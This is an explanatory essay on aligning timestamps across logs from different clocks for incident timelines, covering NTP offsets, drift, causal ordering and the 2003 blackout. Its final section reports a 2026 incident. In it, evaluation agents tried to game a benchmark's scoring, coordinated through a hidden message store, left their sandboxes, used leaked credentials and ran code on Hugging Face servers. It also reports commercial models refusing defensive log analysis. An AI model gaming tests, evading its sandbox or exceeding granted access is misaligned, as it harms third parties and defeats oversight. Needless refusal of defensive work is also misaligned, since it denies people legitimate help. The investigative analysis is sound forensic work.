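A matched request by itself does not reveal the clock offset, because the difference between its two timestamps also contains the travel time. The Network Time Protocol gets around this by using the reply as well. Suppose that a lab sends a request to a cloud host. T1 is the time when the lab sends it, T2 the time when the host receives it, T3 the time when the host sends the reply and T4 the time when the lab receives that. T1 and T4 come from the lab's clock, T2 and T3 from the host's. If the host's clock is ahead by θ, the request travels for a time p and the reply for a time q, then

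T2 − T1 = θ + p

T3 − T4 = θ − q.

The travel time makes the host's clock look further ahead on the way out and less far ahead on the way back. Adding the two lines and halving the result gives

((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2 = θ + (p − q) / 2.

If the two travel times are equal, the last term disappears. This leads to the two formulas in *Analysis and Simulation of the NTP On-Wire Protocols*, a technical description of the protocol:

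offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

round-trip delay = (T4 − T1) − (T3 − T2).

The round-trip delay, p + q, is the time the lab waited minus the time the host spent on the request. Neither travel time can be negative, so p and q cannot differ by more than their sum. The error in the offset, (p − q) / 2, is therefore at most half the round-trip delay.

If T1 = 0.000, T2 = 2.340, T3 = 2.360 and T4 = 0.100 seconds, the reply seems to have arrived more than two seconds before the host sent it, which shows that the clocks disagree. The offset is (2.340 + 2.260) / 2 = 2.300 seconds. The round-trip delay is 0.100 − 0.020 = 0.080 seconds, so the error in the offset is at most 0.040 seconds and the host's clock is between 2.260 and 2.340 seconds ahead.

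The same estimate is possible without matching individual messages. *Symmetrical clock synchronization with time-correlated photon pairs* (2018) describes an experiment in which photons travel in both directions, so shifting one list of detection times against the other produces two peaks in the number of matches. With the travel times in this example, the peaks would be at 2.340 and 2.260 seconds. Their midpoint is the offset, again assuming equal travel times, and the distance between them is the round-trip delay.

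Six hours after the first exchange, the lab and the host exchange another request and reply, and the offset is now 2.516 seconds. It has grown by 0.216 seconds in 21,600 seconds, so the host's clock gains 10 parts per million on the lab's. An investigator now wants to find when a file was deleted, an event that only the host recorded. Suppose the first exchange took place at 09:00:00 on the lab's clock and the host stamped the deletion 12:00:02.408. The deletion lies midway between the exchanges, where the offset is 2.408 seconds, so it happened at 12:00:00.000 on the lab's clock. Using the first offset instead would place it 0.108 seconds too late.

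If both exchanges had a round trip of 0.080 seconds and the clock rate was constant, this correction is also wrong by at most 0.040 seconds. The bound is larger outside the period between the exchanges. For an event six hours after the second exchange, the two errors can combine to 0.120 seconds. Investigators should therefore look for shared events both before and after a disputed one, even if more of them came before it.

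Logs often lack one of the four timestamps. If a web server records only one time per request, that moment can lie anywhere between T1 and T4, and the error can be as large as half the duration of the call. A 40-second tool call can give an error of 20 seconds in either direction, so the shortest calls are the most useful. Where a program reads the clock also matters. *Analysis and Simulation of the NTP On-Wire Protocols* recommends reading it as close to the network hardware as possible, because messages can wait in queues inside the computer. An agent's transcript is likely to record a tool call before the request has passed through those queues.

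### Unequal delays

In the example, the host's clock may really have been 2.270 seconds ahead, with a request that took 0.070 seconds and a reply that took 0.010. Or it may have been 2.330 seconds ahead, with the two travel times swapped. Both cases would produce the same four timestamps, so we cannot tell from the exchange which is true.

More exchanges do not solve the problem if the difference between the two delays stays constant. According to a theorem in *Fundamentals of Large Sensor Networks* (2009), even infinitely many messages in both directions cannot determine the clock rate, the offset and the two delays together. The rate can still be recovered, because a constant difference between the delays shifts every measured offset equally and does not affect how the offset changes over time.

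Mani and colleagues could measure the inequality because they had an accurate clock in Sydney and looked only at servers that took their time directly from a reference such as GPS or an atomic clock. They collected 153,737 periods without a change of route from 462 servers. Unequal delays would have caused a clock error of less than a millisecond in 40 per cent of these periods and a larger error in most of the others. The error can reach hundreds of milliseconds. An error of a few milliseconds would not matter for an approval and a deletion one second apart, but it could reverse the apparent order of two actions by automated agents that react to each other within milliseconds.

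Small messages to a time server are also a favourable case. Gurewitz (2006), in *One-Way Delay Estimation Using Network-Wide Measurements*, points out that halving the round trip assumes the same route, load and priority settings in both directions. An agent may need minutes to upload a large file from a victim's system, while the confirmation returns almost at once. If the receiving server stamps the request only when the upload is complete, the two delays are very unequal. A short request to the same server would be much better for comparing the clocks.

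The distance between two machines sets a minimum delay, since no message travels faster than light. Mani and colleagues use this minimum to narrow the possible clock error. Suppose the lab and the host are 6,000 kilometres apart. Light takes 0.020 seconds to cover that distance, so if the round trip took 0.080 seconds, each direction took between 0.020 and 0.060 seconds. The maximum error in the estimated clock offset falls from 0.040 to 0.020 seconds. This method requires knowing where the machines were, which can be difficult when a cloud provider moves work between data centres.

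### Messages in one direction

Some exchanges have no usable reply, for instance because the sender did not log it. A single message from the lab to the host then shows only that θ is at most T2 − T1, an inequality like the one for the two airline servers. A message in the other direction shows that θ is at least T3 − T4. If all the messages go one way, only one of these limits is available, and the offset could be far from it.

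Many messages sent in one direction reveal how fast one clock runs relative to the other. *Estimation and Removal of Clock Skew from Network Delay Measurements* (Moon, Skelly and Towsley, 1998) examines a 70-minute recording in which packets appeared to take between 31.15 and 31.5 seconds to arrive. Most of this apparent delay must have been clock offset, but nobody can tell from such a recording how much. The shortest apparent delays rose by about 0.1 seconds over the 70 minutes. A steady difference of about 24 parts per million between the clock rates is a more plausible cause than growing congestion, because a few packets usually get through without waiting even in heavy traffic.

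Moon and colleagues measure the rate by fitting a straight line under all the points. The algorithm minimises the sum of the vertical distances between the line and the points, on the condition that no point lies below the line. The points along the lower edge represent the fastest packets, which queues have delayed the least. An ordinary line of best fit would run through the middle of the points, where slow packets could pull it up or down. The method assumes packets of equal size and a constant clock rate.

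Duda, Harrus and colleagues (1987), in *Estimating Global Time in Distributed Systems*, introduced a method for converting machine A's time to machine B's using messages sent in both directions. Poirier and colleagues explain and extend it. Each message becomes a point, with the time on A along the horizontal axis and the time on B along the vertical one. The line that converts A's time to B's must run below every message from A to B and above every message from B to A. The algorithm finds the steepest and the shallowest lines that fit between the two sets of points, and Duda and colleagues suggest using the line that bisects the angle between those two lines.

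In the 09:00 exchange between the lab and the host, the offset lies between 2.260 and 2.340 seconds. In the 15:00 exchange, which has the same round-trip delay, it lies between 2.476 and 2.556. The steepest line through both ranges runs from the bottom of the first to the top of the second and has a rate of 13.7 parts per million, while the shallowest has a rate of 6.3. The estimate of 10 parts per million could therefore be off by more than a third, but every line through both ranges places an event at noon within 0.040 seconds of where that estimate places it.

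A line within the corridor never makes a message arrive before its sender sent it, but a line of best fit can. Poirier and colleagues also calculate the width of the corridor at every point in time, so each converted timestamp has its own maximum error. In their tests, two machines on a fast local network exchanged about one message per second in each direction for two minutes, and the corridor was 47 microseconds wide on average.

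A narrow corridor can be misleading, however. In another series of tests with far more messages, Poirier and colleagues extended the recording from 30 seconds to 16 minutes. The corridor shrank from 33 to 25 microseconds, but more messages appeared to travel faster than the network allowed. The clock rates had changed slightly, which bent the corridor and left less room for a straight line. In a recording of more than four hours, no straight line fitted. The team then tried a fallback method, which made 4 per cent of the messages appear to arrive before they were sent, and a line of best fit, which did so for almost 10 per cent. Even so, when both machines received the same broadcast message, their converted times differed by at most about half a millisecond. A straight line would still have been good enough for an incident timeline that has to be right to a tenth of a second.

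### Comparing three log holders

An investigator can now put the logs of the lab, the host and the victim on one time scale. Suppose that at 09:00 the host's clock is 2.300 seconds ahead of the lab's and the victim's clock is 0.900 seconds behind the host's. The victim's clock should then be 1.400 seconds ahead of the lab's. If the lab and the victim share no events, this calculation is the only link between their logs. Its maximum error is the sum of the maximum errors of the two comparisons. With 0.040 seconds for the first and 0.030 for the second, the total is 0.070 seconds.

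If the lab and the victim do share events, investigators can measure the third difference directly and run a closure check, as they would with telescopes. Suppose the direct measurement is +1.390 seconds, with a maximum error of 0.050. The sum around the triangle is then 2.300 − 0.900 − 1.390 = 0.010 seconds. The three errors together could account for up to 0.120 seconds, so the result is consistent. The direct measurement has to come from separate shared events. If investigators calculate it from the other two differences, the sum is always zero and the check can't detect errors.

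Now suppose that the direct measurement gives +4.400 seconds. The sum is −3.000, which the delays cannot explain. The likely causes are faults that affect only one comparison. An investigator may have paired a request with a retry three seconds later. The victim may have supplied a web server's log for one comparison and a database's log for the other, with different clocks. The comparisons may also refer to different times of day. At a drift of 10 parts per million, a gap of six hours alone would produce a mismatch of 0.216 seconds. Investigators should therefore convert all three differences to the same moment before they look for other causes.

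The mismatch does not show which comparison is wrong. A fourth log holder, such as a package service that exchanged requests with all three parties, can help identify it. Four parties form six pairs and four triangles, and each pair belongs to two triangles. If only the comparison between the lab and the victim is faulty, the two triangles that contain that pair do not close, while the other two do.

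As with telescopes, a clock that is wrong in the same way in every comparison passes the check. If the victim's clock had been one hour further ahead throughout, the sum would still be zero (2.300 + 3,599.100 − 3,601.400 = 0). A victim that deliberately moved all its timestamps by an hour would also pass.

The order of events can still be correct. The measured offset includes the extra hour, so converting the victim's timestamps to the lab's clock removes it. But if investigators use the victim's clock as their link to UTC, every event on the timeline appears an hour late. They can detect this only with another clock whose relation to UTC is known, or with an outside event whose time is certain.

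### Establishing order without clocks

Some clocks are too poor for any of these methods. A machine may have reset its clock several times in a night, or a log may give times only to the minute. Messages can still establish part of the order. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined a relation called "happened before" that makes no use of physical time. It has three rules:

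- If two events belong to the same process and a comes before b in its sequence, a happened before b.
- If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, a happened before b.
- If a happened before b and b happened before c, a happened before c.

Lamport calls two events concurrent if the rules put neither before the other. One may well have happened first, but the messages are not enough to determine which.

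Suppose the lab's system sent an agent's command to the host. The host received it and opened a connection to the victim, whose server then recorded a login and the copying of a secret file. An unbroken chain of messages and log entries connects the command to the copying, so the command came first, however wrong the clocks were. The lab's monitoring software also raised an alert some time after the command. If no further messages passed between the lab and the victim, the alert and the copying are concurrent, and the logs cannot show whether the lab had a warning before the victim lost the file. If the copied file reached the lab through the host, and the lab's log has the alert after the file's arrival, the alert came too late to prevent the copying. If the log has the alert before the file's arrival, the alert could have come before or after the copying.

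Lamport's first rule requires a single sequence of events. A company's log often combines entries from many machines with different clocks, and its order may reflect only when each entry reached storage. Investigators therefore have to treat each machine, and sometimes each program on it, as a separate process. *In System Alignments we Trust!* (2025), which compares recorded behaviour with models of expected behaviour, treats such records as one partially ordered set of events.

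Software can also record the order of events as it runs. In a scheme called vector time, each machine keeps a list of the latest log entry it knows of from every other machine. *Threshold Logical Clocks for Asynchronous Distributed Coordination and Consensus* (2019) uses these lists to determine what a machine could have known at a given point. An intruding agent and its victim are unlikely to have agreed on such a scheme in advance. But *Efficient Timestamps for Capturing Causality* (2016) describes offline algorithms, which take a complete record of events and compute timestamps that reflect the happened-before order. Investigators could apply one of these algorithms to ordinary logs once they have matched the messages.

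Any partial order can be written as a single list, but Lamport shows that several lists can be equally consistent with the messages. A single-column timeline therefore needs a note wherever the order of two entries is arbitrary. Even poor clocks can settle some of these cases, if the converted times differ by more than their maximum error. The messages can also be used to check the clock models, because if a timeline shows a message arriving before it was sent, a clock model or a match must be wrong.

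Two related events can still look concurrent if the logs omit the message that connects them. Lamport gives the example of a person who enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request there. The computers may put the second request first because they have no record of the call. In an incident, an engineer at the lab might see an alert and phone the hosting company, which then shuts down a machine. The two companies' logs would not connect the alert with the shutdown. Investigators can add the connection from phone records by treating the call as a message from the lab to the hosting company.

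## When clocks drift, jump or are mislabelled

The calculations for the lab, the host and the victim assumed that each clock gained or lost time at a constant rate and that all three logs used the same time zone. Logs from a real incident often break one of these assumptions. Investigators can usually find out which by plotting the offset from each shared event against time. If the clock rates are constant, the points lie close to a straight line, with some scatter from network delays. Other faults leave other patterns:

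| Fault | Offset between the two logs | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift | Sloping straight line | One straight-line clock model |
| Changing rate | Curve, often with a daily rhythm | Several short lines joined end to end |
| Clock correction | Sudden step, or a short steep ramp | Cut the log there and fit each segment separately |
| Leap second that only one party smears | Slow change of half a second, a one-second step the other way, slow return | Subtract the known pattern |
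| Paused or restored virtual machine | Sudden drop, then a step back when software resets the clock | Cut the log at both points |
| Wrong time zone | Constant shift of whole, half or quarter hours | Relabel the times, and cut the log where summer time starts or ends |
| Coarse rounding | Scatter as wide as the rounding unit | Treat each timestamp as an interval |
| Backed-up queue | Spikes in one direction only | Leave the late entries out of the fit |

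### Drift and jumps

Steady drift is the easiest clock fault to correct, even when the error has grown large. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *Incident-response without NTP*, a security blog post, describes a hypothetical consultant who has to reconstruct an attack on some web servers a couple of months afterwards, using logs from the web, database and firewall teams. A clock that runs fast by 10 parts per million gains 52 seconds in 60 days, and a linear correction removes all of that error if nobody has reset the clock. The consultant can't just check the clock today and calculate backwards, because someone may have reset it since the attack.

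A clock's drift rate changes because the quartz crystal in an ordinary computer is sensitive to temperature. Suppose a server warms up over a day and its clock's drift rate rises evenly from 5 to 15 parts per million. A straight line through the offsets at the start and end of the day is wrong by 0.108 seconds at the midpoint. If investigators have one more shared event at the midpoint, they can use two lines, which reduces the largest error to 0.027 seconds.

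Jumps do more damage. The standard NTP program removes small errors by running the clock slightly fast or slow, which takes 200 seconds for a tenth of a second, but by default it corrects anything above 0.128 seconds in one step. Suppose the host's clock is 3 seconds fast at a shared event at 13:00 and correct at the next one, at 17:00. If the clock jumped in between, the true time of an entry stamped 15:00:00 is either 15:00:00 or 14:59:57. A straight line through the two offsets would place it at 14:59:58.5, which is wrong either way. Investigators have to split the log at the jump, so they need to know when it happened. The machine's system log often has a message from the time software about the correction. Without one, every entry between the two shared events is uncertain by the full 3 seconds.

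A backward jump can also show up within a single log, where the timestamps go back while the entry numbers keep rising. Sandvik (2018), in *The Reliability Of Clocks As Digital Evidence Under Low Voltage Conditions*, describes a Norwegian court case in which numbers in one of a phone's databases revealed that its clock had gone back 24 hours at a time important to the investigation. Ragnarsson (2013), in *Time skew analysis using web cookies*, automates a related search with a program that uses cookies in a browser's cache to find the separate periods in which a computer's clock had a particular error. An investigator would cut the log between these periods. Ragnarsson tested the program on caches modified to simulate a wrong clock, so how well it works on real evidence remains an open question.

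Sometimes the time source is at fault. *BigTime* (2026), a study of large time services, reports that in 2012 the US Naval Observatory's servers gave a time that was off by ten years. Many routers and many servers running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers, failed. If two log holders follow the same faulty server, their clocks jump together, so the offset between their logs does not change and a plot of the offset looks normal.

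A clock error of a few minutes is easier to miss than an error of years. Microsoft's *Its time for Windows Time* explains that Kerberos, the protocol behind Windows log-ins, stops working when computers' clocks differ by more than five minutes. Somebody on a Windows network will therefore probably notice a clock that is six minutes wrong, but one that is four minutes wrong may go uncorrected for months.

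### Virtual machines and leap seconds

Cloud hosts run most of their customers' programs on virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share physical hardware. If the host pauses a virtual machine for ten minutes, the machine's clock may stop too, leaving its timestamps ten minutes slow until software resets the clock. Restoring a machine from a saved copy can set its clock back to when the copy was made. The host's log usually records the pause or restoration, so it is worth requesting along with the machine's log.

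A virtual machine can also take the wrong time from its physical host. *VMware time synchronization issue*, a blog post by the consultancy CoNetrix, describes a customer's firewall server whose timestamps did not match the neighbouring router's. The firewall's clock was off by five minutes within hours. It ran on a virtual machine that took its time from the physical host, whose date was 26 January when the real date was 17 February.

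Leap seconds are extra seconds that timekeepers occasionally add to UTC to keep it close to the Earth's rotation. Many computers handle one by repeating a second at midnight UTC. Google instead "smears" it by running its clocks about 11.6 parts per million slow from noon to noon. A computer that repeats the second gradually gets half a second ahead of a smeared clock by midnight, drops to half a second behind it, and agrees with it again by the next noon. Investigators can subtract this pattern exactly if they know which method each party used. There has been no leap second since the end of 2016, so for now the problem affects only old logs. Newer logs can still be wrong if they label GPS time as UTC, because GPS time ignores leap seconds and is 18 seconds ahead of UTC.

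### Wrong time zones

A time-zone error is a labelling mistake, and the clock itself may be accurate. In July, a log in Californian time is seven hours behind UTC. If its entries carry no time zone and an investigator reads them as UTC, the offset from another log might come out as −25,197.7 seconds, which combines −25,200 seconds (seven hours) from the time zone with a real clock error of +2.3 seconds. A straight-line model would fit the whole amount as one offset, but it is better to separate the two parts, because the end of daylight saving time in November will change the seven hours to eight without affecting the 2.3 seconds.

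The change to winter time also makes some timestamps ambiguous. In most of the United States, clocks went back an hour on 1 November 2026, so 01:30 local time occurred twice that night. The order of entries in the file can show which 01:30 an entry refers to, and so can an event that also appears in a log kept in UTC.

### Rounding and late entries

Some logs record times only to the second, usually by dropping the fraction, which makes their clocks look half a second slow on average. The lost fraction can't be recovered for any single entry, but several shared events can narrow down the offset between two clocks. For example, if network delay is negligible and the lab sends a request at 10.10 seconds past the minute that the host stamps 12, the host's clock read between 12 and 13, so it is 1.90 to 2.90 seconds ahead. If the lab sends another at 20.65 and the host stamps it 22, the offset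 is between 1.35 and 2.35 seconds. To fit both events, the offset must be between 1.90 and 2.35 seconds.

According to the *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-028-1* (2024) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American power grid, the US energy regulator FERC agreed that low-resolution timestamps from inverters had hindered the analysis of grid disturbances. Inverters connect solar panels and batteries to the grid.

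A backed-up queue can make timestamps wrong even when the clock is right. Suppose a server receives 100 requests in ten seconds, but the program that stamps and writes the log entries handles only four a second. It takes 25 seconds to finish, so the last entry is stamped 15 seconds late. On the plot, the server's clock seems to run increasingly ahead and then suddenly recover. Cutting the log into segments would be the wrong fix, because it would correct for a clock error that doesn't exist and shift correctly stamped entries from the same machine to the wrong time.

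Queueing delays can only make timestamps too late, so the entries with the least delay still show the true clock offset, as in the method of Moon and colleagues. Investigators can fit the clock model to those entries and treat each late entry's timestamp as the latest time its event could have happened. If the queue processes entries in the order they arrive, their sequence also remains usable.

### When timestamps establish an order

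After these repairs, each timestamp still has some error, so the rule from Heinzl and Nissl applies. If t_a and t_b are the converted times of two events, and u_a and u_b the largest errors they can have, it is certain that a came first only if

t_b − t_a > u_a + u_b.

Each uncertainty has to include the error in the clock's offset, the error in its rate multiplied by the time since the nearest shared event, the rounding, and any queueing delay. The rule is too strict for two entries from the same machine, because an error in the offset shifts both by the same amount.

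A two-second clock error can reverse apparent cause and effect. Suppose the victim's clock is 2.0 seconds ahead of the cloud host's. The host's log shows that an agent opened a second connection to the victim, by another route, at 14:20:10.2. The victim's log shows that its firewall blocked the agent's first connection at 14:20:11.0. If the times are not corrected, the firewall seems to have reacted to suspicious behaviour after the agent opened the second connection. On the host's clock, the block came at 14:20:09.0, 1.2 seconds before the agent opened the second connection. The agent may have been working around a restriction, which is a much more serious finding.

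Whether this order is certain depends on how well investigators know the offset. If a request and its reply a few minutes earlier gave an offset of 2.0 seconds, with a maximum error of 0.04 seconds, the 1.2-second gap is easily large enough to establish the order. The host's timestamp needs no conversion, so it adds only rounding error. If the nearest shared event was three days earlier and the clock rate is uncertain by 5 parts per million, drift alone could account for 1.3 seconds, more than the gap, and the order remains uncertain. Even if the order is certain, investigators would need the transcript to prove that the agent reacted to the block.

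Google's Spanner, a database spread over many data centres, builds this uncertainty into its timestamps. A program that asks for the time receives an interval between the earliest and latest times it could be. Google's engineers explained in 2012 that each machine checks its clock every 30 seconds against time servers equipped with GPS receivers or atomic clocks. Between checks, the software assumes that the clock may drift by up to 200 parts per million, so the uncertainty on either side grows from about 1 to 7 milliseconds, then shrinks again at the next check. Spanner gives each change a timestamp no earlier than the latest time it could currently be, and waits until that time has certainly passed before showing the change to anyone. Any change that begins afterwards therefore gets a later timestamp.

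Investigators can also write the times on an incident timeline as intervals, though they can't wait out the uncertainty after the fact. Suppose an alert came between 0 and 4 seconds past the minute, a login between 3 and 7, and a deletion between 6 and 9. The alert certainly preceded the deletion, but the login overlaps with both, so it may have come first, second or last. A list sorted by midpoint would show only the order alert, login, deletion.

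### Measurements of real clocks

Spanner's intervals are reliable because Google controls the clocks, but investigators usually work with clocks that nobody monitored. Schatz, Mohay and Clark (2006), in *A correlation method for establishing provenance of timestamps in digital evidence*, measured computer clocks and found that they depart from common assumptions about their behaviour. They also showed how to recover a computer's past clock behaviour by comparing its timestamps with those from another source. Ordinary browser records were enough, so the method is useful when investigators have the suspect machine but not its network's logs.

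In the survey of web servers that Heinzl and Nissl cite, Buchholz and Tjaden (2007) sampled the servers regularly for over six months. Clocks that were more than 10 seconds off behaved in widely varying ways, and existing clock models explained only some of them. That is a good reason to plot the offsets before fitting a line.

A later and much larger survey suggests that errors of a second or more remained common on users' own devices. APNIC Labs' *What's the Time?* used a script in an online advertisement to collect the time from about 202 million devices over some 80 days and compared it with a server's clock. About 11 per cent were more than a second fast. The method is only accurate to about a second, because the answer takes time to reach the server, but this delay makes a device look slow, so it can't explain the fast ones. Users' devices matter in an incident when they hold the only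 record of a permission or an instruction.

Timestamps in everyday records can also be wrong by minutes. A reader commenting on Raincock's *Computer forensics sometimes its all about timing* described an email thread in which a reply had an earlier timestamp than the question, because one mail server's clock was several minutes off.

### The 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, affecting an estimated 50 million people. Investigators had to combine records from many grid operators and power companies. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), more than 800 events occurred, such as lines disconnecting and generators shutting down. Most fell between 16:06 and 16:12, an average of more than one per second.

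The records disagreed on the time because of the backlogged computers and uncalibrated clocks already mentioned. The U.S./Canada Power Outage Task Force's first timeline, *August 14, 2003 Outage Sequence of Events* (2003), describes both faults. A clock model can correct for an uncalibrated clock but not for a backlog. *Unreliability continues to haunt the grid*, an article in the engineering trade publication ENR, reports that simultaneous events appeared in the records as much as seven minutes apart. Most of the cascade took place within six minutes, so a list sorted by the raw timestamps could have shown one region's collapse as complete before its neighbour's had begun.

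The investigators first gathered the records. From 19 August, US officials interviewed control-room staff, and within another week NERC had requested alarm logs, fault-recorder data, operators' notes and transcripts. Everything went into a single database at NERC's headquarters in New Jersey, which grew to more than 10,000 files and, like a VLBI correlator, gave the analysts access to all the recordings at once.

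They then in effect aligned the logs by shared events, starting from events whose timestamps they could trust and checking each further event against several sources. For example, two companies can both record the disconnection of a power line between them. If one company's clock is reliable and the other's record is four minutes later, the second company's other entries from around that time probably also need to be moved four minutes earlier, provided the cause was a wrong clock and not a backlog. A few recorders were already well synchronised. *Performance of "WAMS East 1" in Providing Dynamic Information*, an assessment of one such network, concludes that its records showed how much well-synchronised data can contribute and made other records easier to integrate.

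The first timeline appeared on 12 September, four weeks after the blackout, with a warning that the investigators still did not know the exact second of some events. It put the failure of the Sammis–Star line, which cut the last high-voltage path from eastern to northern Ohio, at 16:06:03. The final report changed that time to 16:05:57, six seconds earlier, but moved the start of the next group of major Ohio line failures one second later, from 16:08:58 to 16:08:59. Because the corrections differed in size and direction, shifting all the times by the same amount would not have fixed the list. The task force also said that the first timeline did not explain why the blackout happened or who was at fault.

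Robertson and Boston, who describe the blackout's effect on grid monitoring, say it took three months to reconstruct the sequence. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), more than 100 volunteers worked on the wider investigation alongside the staff of NERC and the regional councils. The Task Force concluded that the reconstruction would have been "significantly faster and easier" with more synchronised recorders.

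Its final report therefore recommended that regulators require GPS-synchronised recorders at every type of facility whose data might be needed after a future blackout. The recorders were to timestamp data at the point of observation, which also prevents errors from a backlog further along. The report described the cost as relatively modest and recommended that regulators let companies recover it through their transmission charges.

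FERC approved the main binding standard for clock accuracy, PRC-002-2, in September 2015, more than eleven years after the recommendation (*Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements Reliability Standard*, 2015). The standard, which also absorbed an earlier one, required clocks to stay within 2 milliseconds of UTC (Dagle, *Electric Power Applications of Wide Area Time Synchronized Measurements*, 2021). If clocks meet that limit, the ordering rule makes the order of two events at different sites certain when their timestamps are more than 4 milliseconds apart. In 2003, clocks were minutes apart, so the timestamps alone could not establish the order of most of the cascade.

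A newer standard covers solar farms, wind farms and other plants that use inverters. According to Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*, it took effect on 1 April 2025, with later compliance dates for many plants. NERC's *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources* limits clock error to 1 millisecond for most recording devices in these plants and 100 milliseconds for individual inverter units. It also requires owners to keep the data retrievable for 20 days, provide it within 15 days of a request and use prescribed file formats. If a recorder fails, they have 90 days to restore it or submit a plan for doing so.

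EPRI's *IEEE 2800 and PRC 028 DME Requirements for IBRs* (2024) points out that the limit for individual units is loose because distributing a clock signal within a plant is difficult. Two compliant units can still record events 150 milliseconds apart in the wrong order. A standard from the engineering association IEEE is a thousand times stricter, with limits of 1 microsecond for the plant and 100 microseconds for each unit.

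## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: comparing the parties' timelines

The investigators of the 2003 blackout collected many companies' records in one database and published one timeline. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, several parties published separate timelines based on different logs. Their times for the same step agree to within minutes in some cases and differ by hours in others.

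### The incident

In early July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Tens of thousands of agents worked in parallel, each in a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet and from the other agents. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets cannot be exploited in the way the task requires.

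Many agents with such a task looked for ways to fool the scoring software instead. They found they could leave each other messages in an internal store of software packages, which they also used to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. It concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

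The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. They worked partly from another organisation's sandbox, which ran on the cloud company Modal's servers. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

### The separate reconstructions

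Hugging Face, the victim, published the most detailed sequence. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which appeared on 27 July, combines logs that the agents had left on the Modal-hosted sandbox with logs from the company's own platform. An interactive replay by Hugging Face shows 17,613 actions in about 6,280 clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts that add up to the same total: 3,779 actions on 9 July, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so the total doesn't measure how much damage the agents did.

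Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log. It first tried commercial models, but they refused to process real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours, while such work usually takes days.

OpenAI published a table of key events from 20 April to 20 July, with times in UTC to the minute. The table lists selected milestones, many described as the "first" or "first confirmed" event of their kind, and does not state which log each time comes from.

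Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour and reasoning. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board. The copy's roughly 1.2 million entries, many of them fragments of files, made up more than 70,000 messages and files. Many transcripts had gaps, so the team estimates that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Like Hugging Face, the team relied heavily on AI for the analysis, and this caused errors. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time.

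Outsiders also found traces of the agents' activity. HiddenLayer, a security company, discovered two public repositories in which the agents left files for each other, and catalogued 544 objects there with upload times spanning more than eight hours. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* decoded more than 80,000 pieces of code and data from links that the agents had created with a public link-shortening service. Hugging Face confirmed that this material matched what its own investigators had found.

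These reconstructions are only partly independent. Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines, and OpenAI used the group's findings in its own report. If OpenAI and METR give the same time for an event, both may have taken it from the same log.

The records also start at different points, which greatly changes how long the intrusion seems to have lasted. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, says that Hugging Face's reconstruction runs from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July, or almost 108 hours, but this reconstruction begins with the agents' activity on the Modal-hosted sandbox. In OpenAI's table, a Hugging Face server first disclosed internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, and an agent first ran a command on one at 16:07 that day. The intrusion lasted about 58 hours if measured from the first disclosure to Hugging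 Face's last record, or about 46 hours if measured from the first command. Either of these figures is a better measure of how long Hugging Face's own systems were exposed.

### How the companies recognised a single incident

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. OpenAI had no reason yet to suspect its own agents. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring software raised an alert about unusual activity in its research systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face.

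The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of these credentials in response to the intrusion. Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, similarly reports that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the hostname of OpenAI's package store and the same Organization 1 account.

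The matching credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because some of those the agents used had been publicly exposed and two unrelated intruders could have found them. OpenAI therefore describes this match as making a common incident possible. An unrelated intruder would have had little reason to mention the hostname of OpenAI's package store, and even less reason to also use the same outside account. Together, the three matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

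The matches did not require comparing clocks, so they would have been just as convincing if one company's timestamps had been a day off. But they show only that both companies were investigating the same intrusion. To tell whether an action in OpenAI's records came before or after one in Hugging Face's, investigators need comparable times or a chain of messages linking the two actions.

### Milestones in both companies' timelines

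Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), which summarizes Hugging Face's timeline, gives clock times for several steps that also appear in OpenAI's report. The table compares four of these steps, with times in UTC. "Root" means full control of a machine, and a "cluster" is a group of servers managed together.

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI | OpenAI's time minus Hugging Face's |
|---|---|---|---|
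| Control of the Modal-hosted sandbox, 9 July | 04:01 (first root command) | 08:30 (first code execution) | +4 h 29 min |
| | | 11:34 (first confirmed root access) | +7 h 33 min |
| Access to stored secrets, 11 July | 20:23 | 20:18 (VPN key) | −5 min |
| Cluster-wide access, 11 July | 22:43 | Around midnight | About +1 h 17 min |
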